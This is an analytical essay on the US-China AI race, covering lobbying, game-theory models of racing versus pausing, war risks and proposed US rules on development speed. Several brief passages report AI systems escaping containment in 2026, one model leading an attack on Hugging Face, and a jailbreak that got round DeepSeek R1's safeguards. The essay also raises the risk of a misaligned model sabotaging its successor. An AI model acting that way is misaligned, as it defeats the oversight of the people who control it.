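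Anthropic agrees with more of this than its conclusions suggest. It too writes that "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, and it describes a continuing contest over who shapes the technology's rules. It also thinks that leaks have kept Chinese labs close to American ones. Arbel and Tokson recount Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They take this as evidence that leads do not last, while Anthropic thinks the government should help stop such leaks.

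Its two scenarios for 2028 differ mainly in whether that happens. In the first, Washington cracks down on distillation and chip smuggling and stops Chinese labs from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. The most important new American capabilities then reach China only in 2029 or 2030. Democracies have time to set the rules, and the United States has more leverage over Beijing. In the second, Washington leaves these gaps open and Chinese models stay a few months behind. China's military hackers gain access to more foreign infrastructure, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries.

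The disagreement is largely about whether governments can stop the leaks. Arbel and Tokson think AI leaks more easily than other technologies, but they admit that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. Those technologies depend on factories, huge investments and practical know-how that rivals can't get from a paper. Anthropic's plan relies on chips, which depend on those same chipmaking machines, and a lab that copies an idea still needs computing power to use it. Anthropic's argument is stronger here, at least while China cannot make enough advanced chips of its own.

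Arbel and Tokson respond that o1 moved part of the contest from chips to algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which also need computing power. They also disagree about AI that improves itself, and nobody has enough experience with it to settle the question. Anthropic expects a lead in computing power to compound as models help build their successors. Arbel and Tokson accept that this could produce a lasting lead if growth were exponential, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. China is strong in electricity, and Chan says it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025.

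Anthropic also wants an American lead because it considers Chinese labs less careful. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures give some reason to worry about misuse, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a lab can contain its own agents. The known containment failures of 2026 happened at American companies and a British institute, though Chinese labs may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

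Anthropic also expects China to engage more productively on safety if the United States is well ahead, but it gives little support for this. A country that is far behind might accept limits to stop the leader from pulling further away, or it might equally refuse them because they would leave it permanently second. Graylin adds that controls push the two countries' industries apart, which reduces Washington's bargaining power.

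A lead over China would also not put any American lab ahead of the others. If Chinese AI were two years behind, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could still be level with one another and competing for the same customers. In the models of competition between companies, that is enough to produce a dangerous race. The lead would make developers more careful only if the government used it to impose rules, or if fear of China had been a major reason they were rushing.

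Graylin compares the situation to another game, the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. He says the United States is chasing superintelligence, the stag, while China collects hares by putting AI to practical use. The comparison usefully illustrates two countries with different goals, but the game theory doesn't fit, because an American company might well build superintelligence without China's help, which is what frightens people about it.

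### How rivalry between states could reach a developer

A government's fear of a foreign rival can shorten a company's tests only if it changes something the company faces, such as a rule, a budget or a customer's demands.

The clearest documented case of competition with China affecting developers concerns regulation. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 that would have let agencies examine the most capable models before release. Developers would have submitted the models voluntarily, 14 to 90 days in advance, according to a New York Times report cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Trump postponed the signing hours before the ceremony, saying that the United States was leading China and he didn't want "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing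 signing an executive order on AI*, 2026).

Trump appears to have spared developers a safety check because of China, but even if he believed that argument, he may have acted that day because businessmen pressed him to. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* repeats a report by the news site Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had pushed for the delay. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta both build models that the review might have held up.

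Despite the postponement, by 2 June Trump had issued an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. If the report about the draft was right, the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30. This suggests that rivalry with China can weaken a safety measure without preventing it.

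Trump postponed the order because he thought the United States was ahead. That is also awkward for Anthropic, which hopes that a larger American lead would make governments less reluctant to regulate. Politicians can resist regulation to protect a lead just as easily as to catch up.

Trump had already revoked a stronger rule in January 2025, an order by Biden that compelled companies to share safety test results for sufficiently capable models before release. Sacks argued that DeepSeek's R1 had proved Trump right, since Biden had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But R1 came out on the same day that Trump revoked the order, so it is unlikely to have been the reason. General fear of China and Trump's dislike of regulation may both have contributed.

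Help with money and energy works differently, because it lets developers build bigger systems sooner but doesn't necessarily make them careless. The Action Plan's promise to speed up infrastructure projects is a documented example, and the race was the justification given. Trump also endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project backed by technology companies. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats it as an example of a project whose supporters appeal to the need to stay competitive. Most of the American money is private, though, and companies that expected to profit from data centres would have wanted them anyway. In China, the state has more direct influence, because it supports the companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment.

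Military contracts give developers a customer that cares about beating a foreign rival. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after officials and contractors had warned of China's ambitions. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Neither company was among the developers that train the most capable models, so these awards are weak evidence of how those developers behave.

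The armed forces may reward developers for speed less than their leaders' speeches suggest. Graylin cites reports that the United States planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was 20 months old, because approval for sensitive military use can take more than a year. The military also needed a version without the standard guardrails. Military contracts like this could lead a developer to loosen safeguards for one customer, but they give it little reason to release its next model a month earlier.

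The effect of secrecy on safety is harder to judge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns. In the United States, the White House has issued a memo on distillation by Chinese labs, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill against it. These measures encourage labs to guard their models more closely, which is partly good for safety because thieves can remove a model's safeguards. But Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race*, from Tsinghua University in China, argues that treating AI as a race also makes sharing information about risks politically sensitive. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy as well. Chan says American developers have pulled back from publishing research as its scale and cost have grown.

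People also cite China as a general argument against slowing down. According to Garekar (2026), *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, China was part of Trump's reason for rejecting the slower pace that Amodei and Altman backed in September 2026. Companies could still pause on their own, but his refusal made a rule covering all of them less likely.

This may be the most important of these effects. Only the national government could end the commercial race at home, and rivalry with another state can discourage it from doing so. That can do damage even if the rivalry doesn't frighten any individual developer into skipping a test.

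American rhetoric can have a similar effect in China. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's comment, relayed by an American researcher, but it fits what Arbel and Tokson call a security dilemma, in which each country takes steps it considers defensive and the other reads them as threats and responds. In this way, talk of a race could draw China into one, as Rendall and colleagues fear.

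### Who promoted the story

Some critics argue that companies sold the idea of a race to governments, rather than governments pushing companies into one. Transformer's article gives the most detailed version of this argument. The paper it draws on, which Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, examines how technology companies and investors have used rivalry with China to pursue policies they wanted.

Technology executives and investors have often cited competition with China in their lobbying. In 2018 Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". A Meta-funded group ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China. OpenAI's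 Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that Anthropic and Google also framed their comments around international competition. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, people with industry interests have used the arms-race idea more than anyone else since the mid-2010s, mostly to resist regulation.

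People in these debates cite China in support of very different arguments. Sacks defended repealing American rules by saying that China might not have similar ones. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, quotes the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, who warned senators against copying the regulations that China did have. Graylin says that China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world, and that its government reviews models before public release. The claim that China will race ahead because it has no rules is therefore doubtful. But much of its regulation may protect the Communist Party's political control and do little to prevent a catastrophe.

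Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China when it asks for stricter chip controls and better testing of dangerous capabilities. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Different companies have succeeded with different administrations, since Biden's policy was closer to what Anthropic wanted and Trump's has been closer to what Nvidia wants.

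He and Heeks reviewed academic and policy writing on the "AI cold war" and concluded that officials and policy commentators largely drove the idea, because they saw AI as vital to national security and ideological competition. Critics in the same literature argue that the idea serves technology companies and defence contractors. Both accounts can be true, since officials who already fear China are more receptive to companies seeking contracts.

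Transformer's evidence partly supports this broader explanation. Several people who designed Biden's export controls came from research organisations and had worried about dangerous AI before they had any connection to a company's sales. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded some of those organisations. The article discloses that the foundation also provides most of Transformer's funding, so the publication was not just defending its funder.

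Amodei's record shows that it can be hard to separate a sincere worry from an argument that serves a company's interests. In 2017, according to the Cairo Review, he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Anthropic still says that a close race is dangerous, but it now argues that the United States should avoid one by getting well ahead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that remedy, but that doesn't mean Amodei adopted it for that reason.

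### What came first

If governments started the developers' race, the developers should have sped up after the governments did. The main events give a mixed picture:

| Date | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Google publishes the transformer | China aims to become a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| 2020–2021 | OpenAI releases GPT-3; former employees found Anthropic | A US commission urges a fivefold rise in military AI spending |
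| October 2022 | | The United States sharply restricts chip exports to China |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 | |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order |
| July 2025 | | The White House publishes "Winning the Race" |

China's 2017 plan came before nearly all the American lobbying that Transformer describes. Companies may have exaggerated the threat, but they could cite a real document. The chip controls preceded ChatGPT by a month, so the chatbot boom cannot have caused them, although GPT-3 had already alarmed some of the people who influenced policy.

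The timing looks different for AGI, where the government seems to have been reacting to American companies, which had begun the work without being told that they had to beat China. OpenAI had built GPT-3 by 2020, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about its pace. Transformer reports that senior Biden administration officials became increasingly concerned about AGI only after ChatGPT. Altman's 2017 appeal to intelligence officials suggests that OpenAI was already thinking about China, but no government was pressing him to go faster.

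Chinese developers mostly reacted to American ones. ChatGPT's success had shown many companies what was possible, and DeepSeek's R1 later followed OpenAI's o1. Meta's scramble to understand R1 is evidence that an American developer also changed its work because of a Chinese model. But this was commercial competition between firms in rival countries, and Meta would presumably have responded the same way to a French company's model.

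The effects of government rhetoric are easier to find from 2025 onwards. The Action Plan promised faster construction and fewer rules, and the four largest American spenders then planned their $650 billion for 2026. The companies would probably have spent heavily to win customers anyway, so the order of events does not show how much the policy added. The evidence for the executive order of May 2026 is more specific, and includes a named decision, a stated reason and a reported difference of up to 60 days in how long the government could examine a model.

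## What rivalry between states adds to the danger

A shorter government review can cause harm only through the models that developers then release, but rivalry between states also creates dangers that better training and testing would not remove. Rendall and colleagues distinguish three risks of an AI race: a country could lose it, it could lead to war, and people could lose control of the AI. They treat the first two as new versions of familiar problems in international relations. The third is new, and they think it could be far worse.

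Losing the race to superintelligence would mostly endanger the losing state, but winning could also harm the winner's own citizens, because superintelligence would give their government new means of coercion. An American monopoly, for example, could empower a dictator in the United States. War and loss of control over AI threaten people in every country.

### Preventive attack

A state launches a preventive attack when it expects to be weaker later. Suppose China's leaders believed that an American company was six months from superintelligence and that the US government could then disarm China. They might prefer to strike American data centres now, despite the grave risks. They would not be reassured if the company worked more carefully, because a superintelligence that reliably obeyed the US government would probably frighten them more than an unreliable one.

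Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop its AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Such progress could also end the disbelief that makes an attack unlikely today.

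The record of earlier arms races is mildly reassuring. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager review research on whether such races lead to war. Early studies found that rapid arming and war tended to go together, but later ones found this only for some kinds of race. Sample's 1997 study linked most arms races to a higher chance of conflict, but not those that involved nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. The rivalry between the United States and China resembles these exceptions. However, past arms races mostly added weapons of existing kinds, and a technology that suddenly shifted the balance of power might have different effects.

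### Misjudged strength and nuclear deterrence

Two states can also end up at war because each expects to win. Spies can count planes and missiles, but nobody has a good way to measure how much AI adds to an army's strength, and Rendall and colleagues note that even the standard tests of AI capabilities are often wrong. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already crippled it. In a crisis, its leaders might also have to decide quickly using large amounts of AI-generated data, some of it planted by the enemy or a third party.

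The most alarming change in strength would be the loss of a nuclear deterrent. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help build a missile defence that lets nothing through. James Fearon, a political scientist and contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), disagrees. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly.

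Rendall and colleagues answer that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack. That is reasonable, because leaders in a crisis act on what they believe. But the size of the danger is very hard to judge, since leaders could believe almost anything about a technology that nobody has seen. If Fearon is right about the countermeasures, governments could lower this risk by convincing one another's generals that their deterrents would survive.

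Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. The reply shows that a danger can be real even when it is hard to conceive of, but it doesn't help estimate how likely this one is.

### Automating military decisions

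Military AI speeds up war and leaves people less time to decide, which tempts governments to delegate more decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders, is a precedent for automating part of a launch decision. Several governments have given assurances that they will keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so, especially a weaker one that was losing ground.

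AI might be less prone to panic and wishful thinking than a frightened president, and it could help states monitor arms control agreements. But Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's view that a machine programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Adversaries can also manipulate current AI systems with cleverly chosen inputs, and officers may trust the systems too much.

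Careful developers could reduce some of these faults, so the danger from military automation depends partly on their practices. But a president would get more minutes to decide only if the armed forces on both sides showed restraint, and each would want to know that the other was holding back too.

### Two kinds of dilemma

State rivalry adds to the risk of losing control of AI mainly by making everyone go faster. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment research, divert money and people from it, and make the two countries less willing to share what they learn. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

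Whether a government accepts such a gamble depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever the other state does. In a trust dilemma, a state prefers to stop if it expects the other to stop. The earlier game, in which a hurried victory could ruin the winner, is an example of a trust dilemma.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. It starts from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. But a decisive advantage would also give the rival a strong reason to attack before the race ends, and a state that puts survival first should be very reluctant to build something that might escape its control. Anyone who favors racing therefore has to explain why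 survival matters so much more when the threat is China winning than when it is losing control of the AI.

A government might think that it will almost certainly be defeated if it stops and that it is unlikely to lose control of AI if it races. Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker against a leader with those beliefs. Calculating when a pause is the better choice requires numerical estimates of both dangers.

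### When a pause pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) supply such numbers in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, an unreviewed paper on a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser scores 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states score −*C*, so *C* = 3 means that catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

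A state that pauses takes every precaution, and the model assumes that any AI it builds is completely safe. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, but gains an edge of 0.15 in capability over a pausing rival. The chance that a state wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/σ)),

where *d* is its total edge and σ is the uncertainty about how capability turns into success. With σ = 0.1, a state that races against an equal but pausing rival wins 82% of the time. If *W* = 1 and *C* = 1, its average score is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. Both states would score 0.50 if both paused, so racing pays.

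The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these average scores for two equal states:

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Both pause | Race while the other pauses | Pause while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At a cost of 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 0.28 when they could have had 0.50. At a cost of 3, they face a trust dilemma, in which each does best to copy the other. At a cost of 10, each does best to pause even if the other races. The prisoner's dilemma gives way to the trust dilemma at a cost of about 1.6, and pausing becomes the best choice whatever the other does at about 8.9.

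Between those thresholds, each state has to judge how likely the other is to pause. By the same arithmetic, pausing is the better bet at *C* = 2 only if a state is at least 79% confident that its rival will pause. The required confidence falls to 48% at *C* = 3 and 20% at *C* = 5. The worse two governments think a catastrophe would be, therefore, the less evidence of each other's conduct they would need in order to pause.

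A lead makes the state ahead more willing to pause and the state behind less willing. A state that is ahead by 0.2 in capability will pause alongside its rival however bad a catastrophe would be, because it will probably win anyway. It will pause even if its rival races once *C*, the harm from a catastrophe, exceeds about 1.4. But the state behind will join a pause only once *C* exceeds about 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two are equal. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. This counts against Anthropic's hope that a large American lead would make China more cooperative. The leader's caution does lower the risk, though. At this gap, the chance of catastrophe is about 6% when only the follower races and 15% when both do.

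In other models too, the size of the danger can make cooperation possible. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that mutual restraint can last once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that adding shared existential risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published both papers.

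The word "pause" is misleading in the moratorium model, because when both states pause, one of them still wins the prize, only more safely. That chance of winning gives each state an average of 0.50. A real moratorium would keep the prize from both states while it lasted. Governments that badly wanted superintelligence would find this less attractive, so the true thresholds could be higher. The model also treats a paused state's AI as perfectly safe, which nobody knows how to achieve.

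Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe. They cite open letters, polls of Americans, Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the international declaration signed at Bletchley Park that year and the safety institutes founded afterwards. But Trump has since revoked Biden's order. Most of this evidence also comes from the United States and Britain, and a joint pause would require China's government to be worried too. Two of the paper's writers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper and the one by Rendall and colleagues, so the two are not independent support for restraint.

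### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion with a model in which the race is already under way. The first state to deploy AGI pays an investment cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the AI is safe, which happens with probability π. If the AI is unsafe, both states lose *D*. When the second state gets no share of the prize, the average results are:

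First to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Second: −(1 − π)*D*

A state expects the same loss from catastrophe whether it goes first or second, so that loss doesn't affect which it prefers. Suppose the AI has an 85% chance of being safe, the prize is 100, the investment costs 10 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000. The first state expects to lose 75 and the second to lose 150. Each therefore wants to deploy first, even though both expect to lose from deployment. If the loss from catastrophe is 2,000, the expected losses rise to 225 and 300, and going first is still better by 75.

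Tan calls the range of prizes in which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, deploying first beats coming second once the prize exceeds about 12, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only above about 188. If the loss from catastrophe is 2,000, the upper limit rises to about 365 and the lower one does not change, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states gamble against their own interests.

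A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, then at *D* = 1,000 deploying first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 50. It would rather deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing. Both states can think this way at once. The argument that America must stay ahead because Chinese labs are less careful is a worrying example of this reasoning.

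Tan's model and Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model both assume that catastrophe hurts everyone, and both allow the winner to take everything. They differ on what happens to a state that waits. In the moratorium model, waiting can avert the catastrophe because the rival may wait too. Even if the rival races, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of winning safely when the two are equally capable. Tan's model assumes that the rival will deploy if this state doesn't, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting gives up the prize without reducing the danger.

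Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys. If that outcome scores 0 in the first example, a state that trusts its rival to wait will also wait, since deploying would bring an expected loss of 75, but a state that expects its rival to deploy will try to go first, since it would rather lose 75 than 150. The example is then a trust dilemma, and the suicide region describes what happens once trust has failed. The severity of the catastrophe matters again, because it gives both states a reason to wait.

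Tan supports the model by noting that AI development accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. Rivalry among American companies would also explain this, and so would managers' belief that the experts were wrong. Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs, for example by leading governments to penalise reckless deployment or share the prize. In the moratorium model, the same disaster could persuade both states that *C* is above the threshold. After the hacking incidents of 2026, Trump refused to slow down but agreed to talk to China about AI, so governments' first reactions don't clearly support either model.

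In Tan's model, a state can have an incentive to deploy AI before doing so benefits the two states together. Sharing the prize would remove that incentive only if the state that came second received a large share, about 48% in the first example. A winner that had just gained overwhelming power could refuse to hand over that share, and no court could force it to.

### What rivals know about each other

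What a state expects its rival to do matters a great deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that whether the two should know more about each other depends on what they learn and on how strongly a small lead affects the result. Their model resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between teams, except that luck can let the weaker state win. A setting called decisiveness, *m*, controls how much luck matters. A state that outperforms its rival by 0.1 wins 55% of the time when *m* = 2 and 88% when *m* = 20.

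More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can greatly improve its chance of winning by cutting a few precautions. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Unless the race is highly decisive, it is safer for each state to know both sides' capabilities than only its own, because the drop in danger when rivals discover they are far apart outweighs the rise when they discover they are close.

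An AI race could have high or low decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a version of an existing one, which describes most new AI models. They expect low decisiveness when developers must search widely for something that works, and nobody knows the route to superintelligence. Uncertainty also helps in the moratorium model. Raising uncertainty (σ) from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the harm from catastrophe at which equal states would pause together from about 1.6 to 0.8, and the harm at which either would pause alone from 8.9 to 2.2.

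Wrong beliefs about a rival can push a state into an unnecessary race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how American uncertainty about Germany's progress favoured speed over caution in the atomic bomb project, even though the physicist Edward Teller worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said that he would not have helped if he had known that the Germans would fail. American officials who overestimate China's drive towards AGI could repeat that mistake. But even a state that knows its rival is behind needs verification to tell whether the rival would keep a promise to stop.

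Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. Each state then relies partly on the other's precautions and has less reason to take its own. The assumption that both sides affect safety fits AI better than the simpler assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, because a company in second place can also lose control of a model.

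### When companies choose the speed

All these models treat a country as one player that decides how fast to develop AI. This fits the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme, two of the cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, because governments ran both. It doesn't fit the United States in 2026 well, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work while the president opposed a slowdown. In the models' terms, the country was racing and pausing at the same time. Chinese companies also compete with one another, though their government could probably redirect them more easily. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that a president facing elections every four years may put winning the next one ahead of what is best for the country.

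The game-theory models are still useful for understanding the decisions that governments do make. "Race" can mean leaving companies free, and "pause" can mean imposing a common rule on them. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse such a rule whatever Beijing did, while one in a trust dilemma would accept it if Beijing did the same. Trump said he postponed the May 2026 order because he wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead, which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. Governments also decide directly on military AI and whether to attack.

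The danger of war doesn't depend much on whether companies or governments set the pace of AI development. A foreign government that feared superintelligence would fear it just as much if a private company had built it for profit. A purely commercial race in California could therefore provoke a preventive attack, even if the US government had never asked companies to hurry. Companies would be moving fast because of commercial competition, but the foreign government would see their product as a military threat because of its rivalry with the United States.

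These models leave out more when the danger is loss of control. Even if two governments trusted each other completely and both wanted a pause, their companies would carry on unless somebody stopped them. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms in a position similar to that of states in a trust dilemma. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, where each keeps going in the hope that another will stop first.

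Companies that count only their own losses may also tolerate a higher risk of catastrophe than governments would. Washington could therefore want a pause that none of its companies would choose. But companies have less reason than governments to care which country leads, so Washington might also press for speed when its companies would rather slow down.

The number of separate decisions matters even when everyone means well. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for all. Suppose each actor has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous AI to be safe. If two governments make the decision, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 19%. If six companies do, it is 47%. (This assumes that their errors are independent. Companies that use similar tests would tend to make the same mistakes, which would bring the second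 figure down.)

Private control also makes it harder for governments to judge each other's intentions. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Chinese officials could have learned very little about whether Washington wanted to slow down, because the company had made the decision and could reverse it. They could also mistake an American company's launch, meant to win customers, for a sign that the US government was speeding up.

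## What one country can achieve alone

A government could remove some of that confusion by setting the pace through a common rule for every developer. No American developer would then gain on another, though foreign developers would still catch up. American labs may be only weeks apart, but China is probably several months behind them, so the United States has more room to slow down than any one American company does.

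Some developers say they don't want to decide the pace of AI themselves. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments should decide it, rather than any single lab.

### The rules that exist

None of the main American measures so far limits the speed of AI development. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

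Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the findings of both. The Accord covers training as well as release, so it should apply to a model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. But it doesn't specify a common auditor or a standard way of testing, so two companies could pass very different audits.

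According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, go further in that they are compulsory. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that both mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about dangerous results. Both laws also protect employees who report violations. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE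 Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | Limits speed? | Requires safety work? | Requires outside audits? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Monitoring and repairs, voluntarily | Yes, voluntarily | Signed; companies are setting it up |
| California, SB 53 | No | Mainly testing and disclosure | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Mainly testing and disclosure | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
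| June 2026 executive order | No | No; it asks for early access to models | No, but the government may assess them | In force, voluntary for developers |

The executive order in the last row is the weakened version of the one Trump postponed in May, as Defense One reports in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A proposed federal framework would require evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government body, before a model's release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore hardly delay anyone. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend giving it at least $84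 million a year.

### What a rule on speed could look like

The AI Futures Project has proposed four ways for the US government to slow the country's AI developers. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The group thinks the government could order this today with very little preparation.

The second option would let capability research continue on a small scale. Companies might have to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. A regulator would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, so companies would have to publish nearly all the results from the 25%. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then be paying for discoveries that its competitors could use.

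A third rule would let companies use an AI model in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the process by which each model helps build the next, and delay when a misaligned model could first sabotage its successor.

The last option is a limit on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government might require companies to keep their chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. The group considers this the ideal option if someone can do it competently, because it would reward a company for any safeguard that works. It is also the easiest to abuse, since a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and risk estimates are harder to check than shares of computing power.

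### How far ahead the United States is

Any of these rules would use up some of the American lead, so the size of that lead matters. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead in capability at four to eight months. Alexander estimated in 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and thought this gave it a lead of one to two years. The capability lead is probably shorter partly because Chinese labs can learn from American models without repeating all the work behind them.

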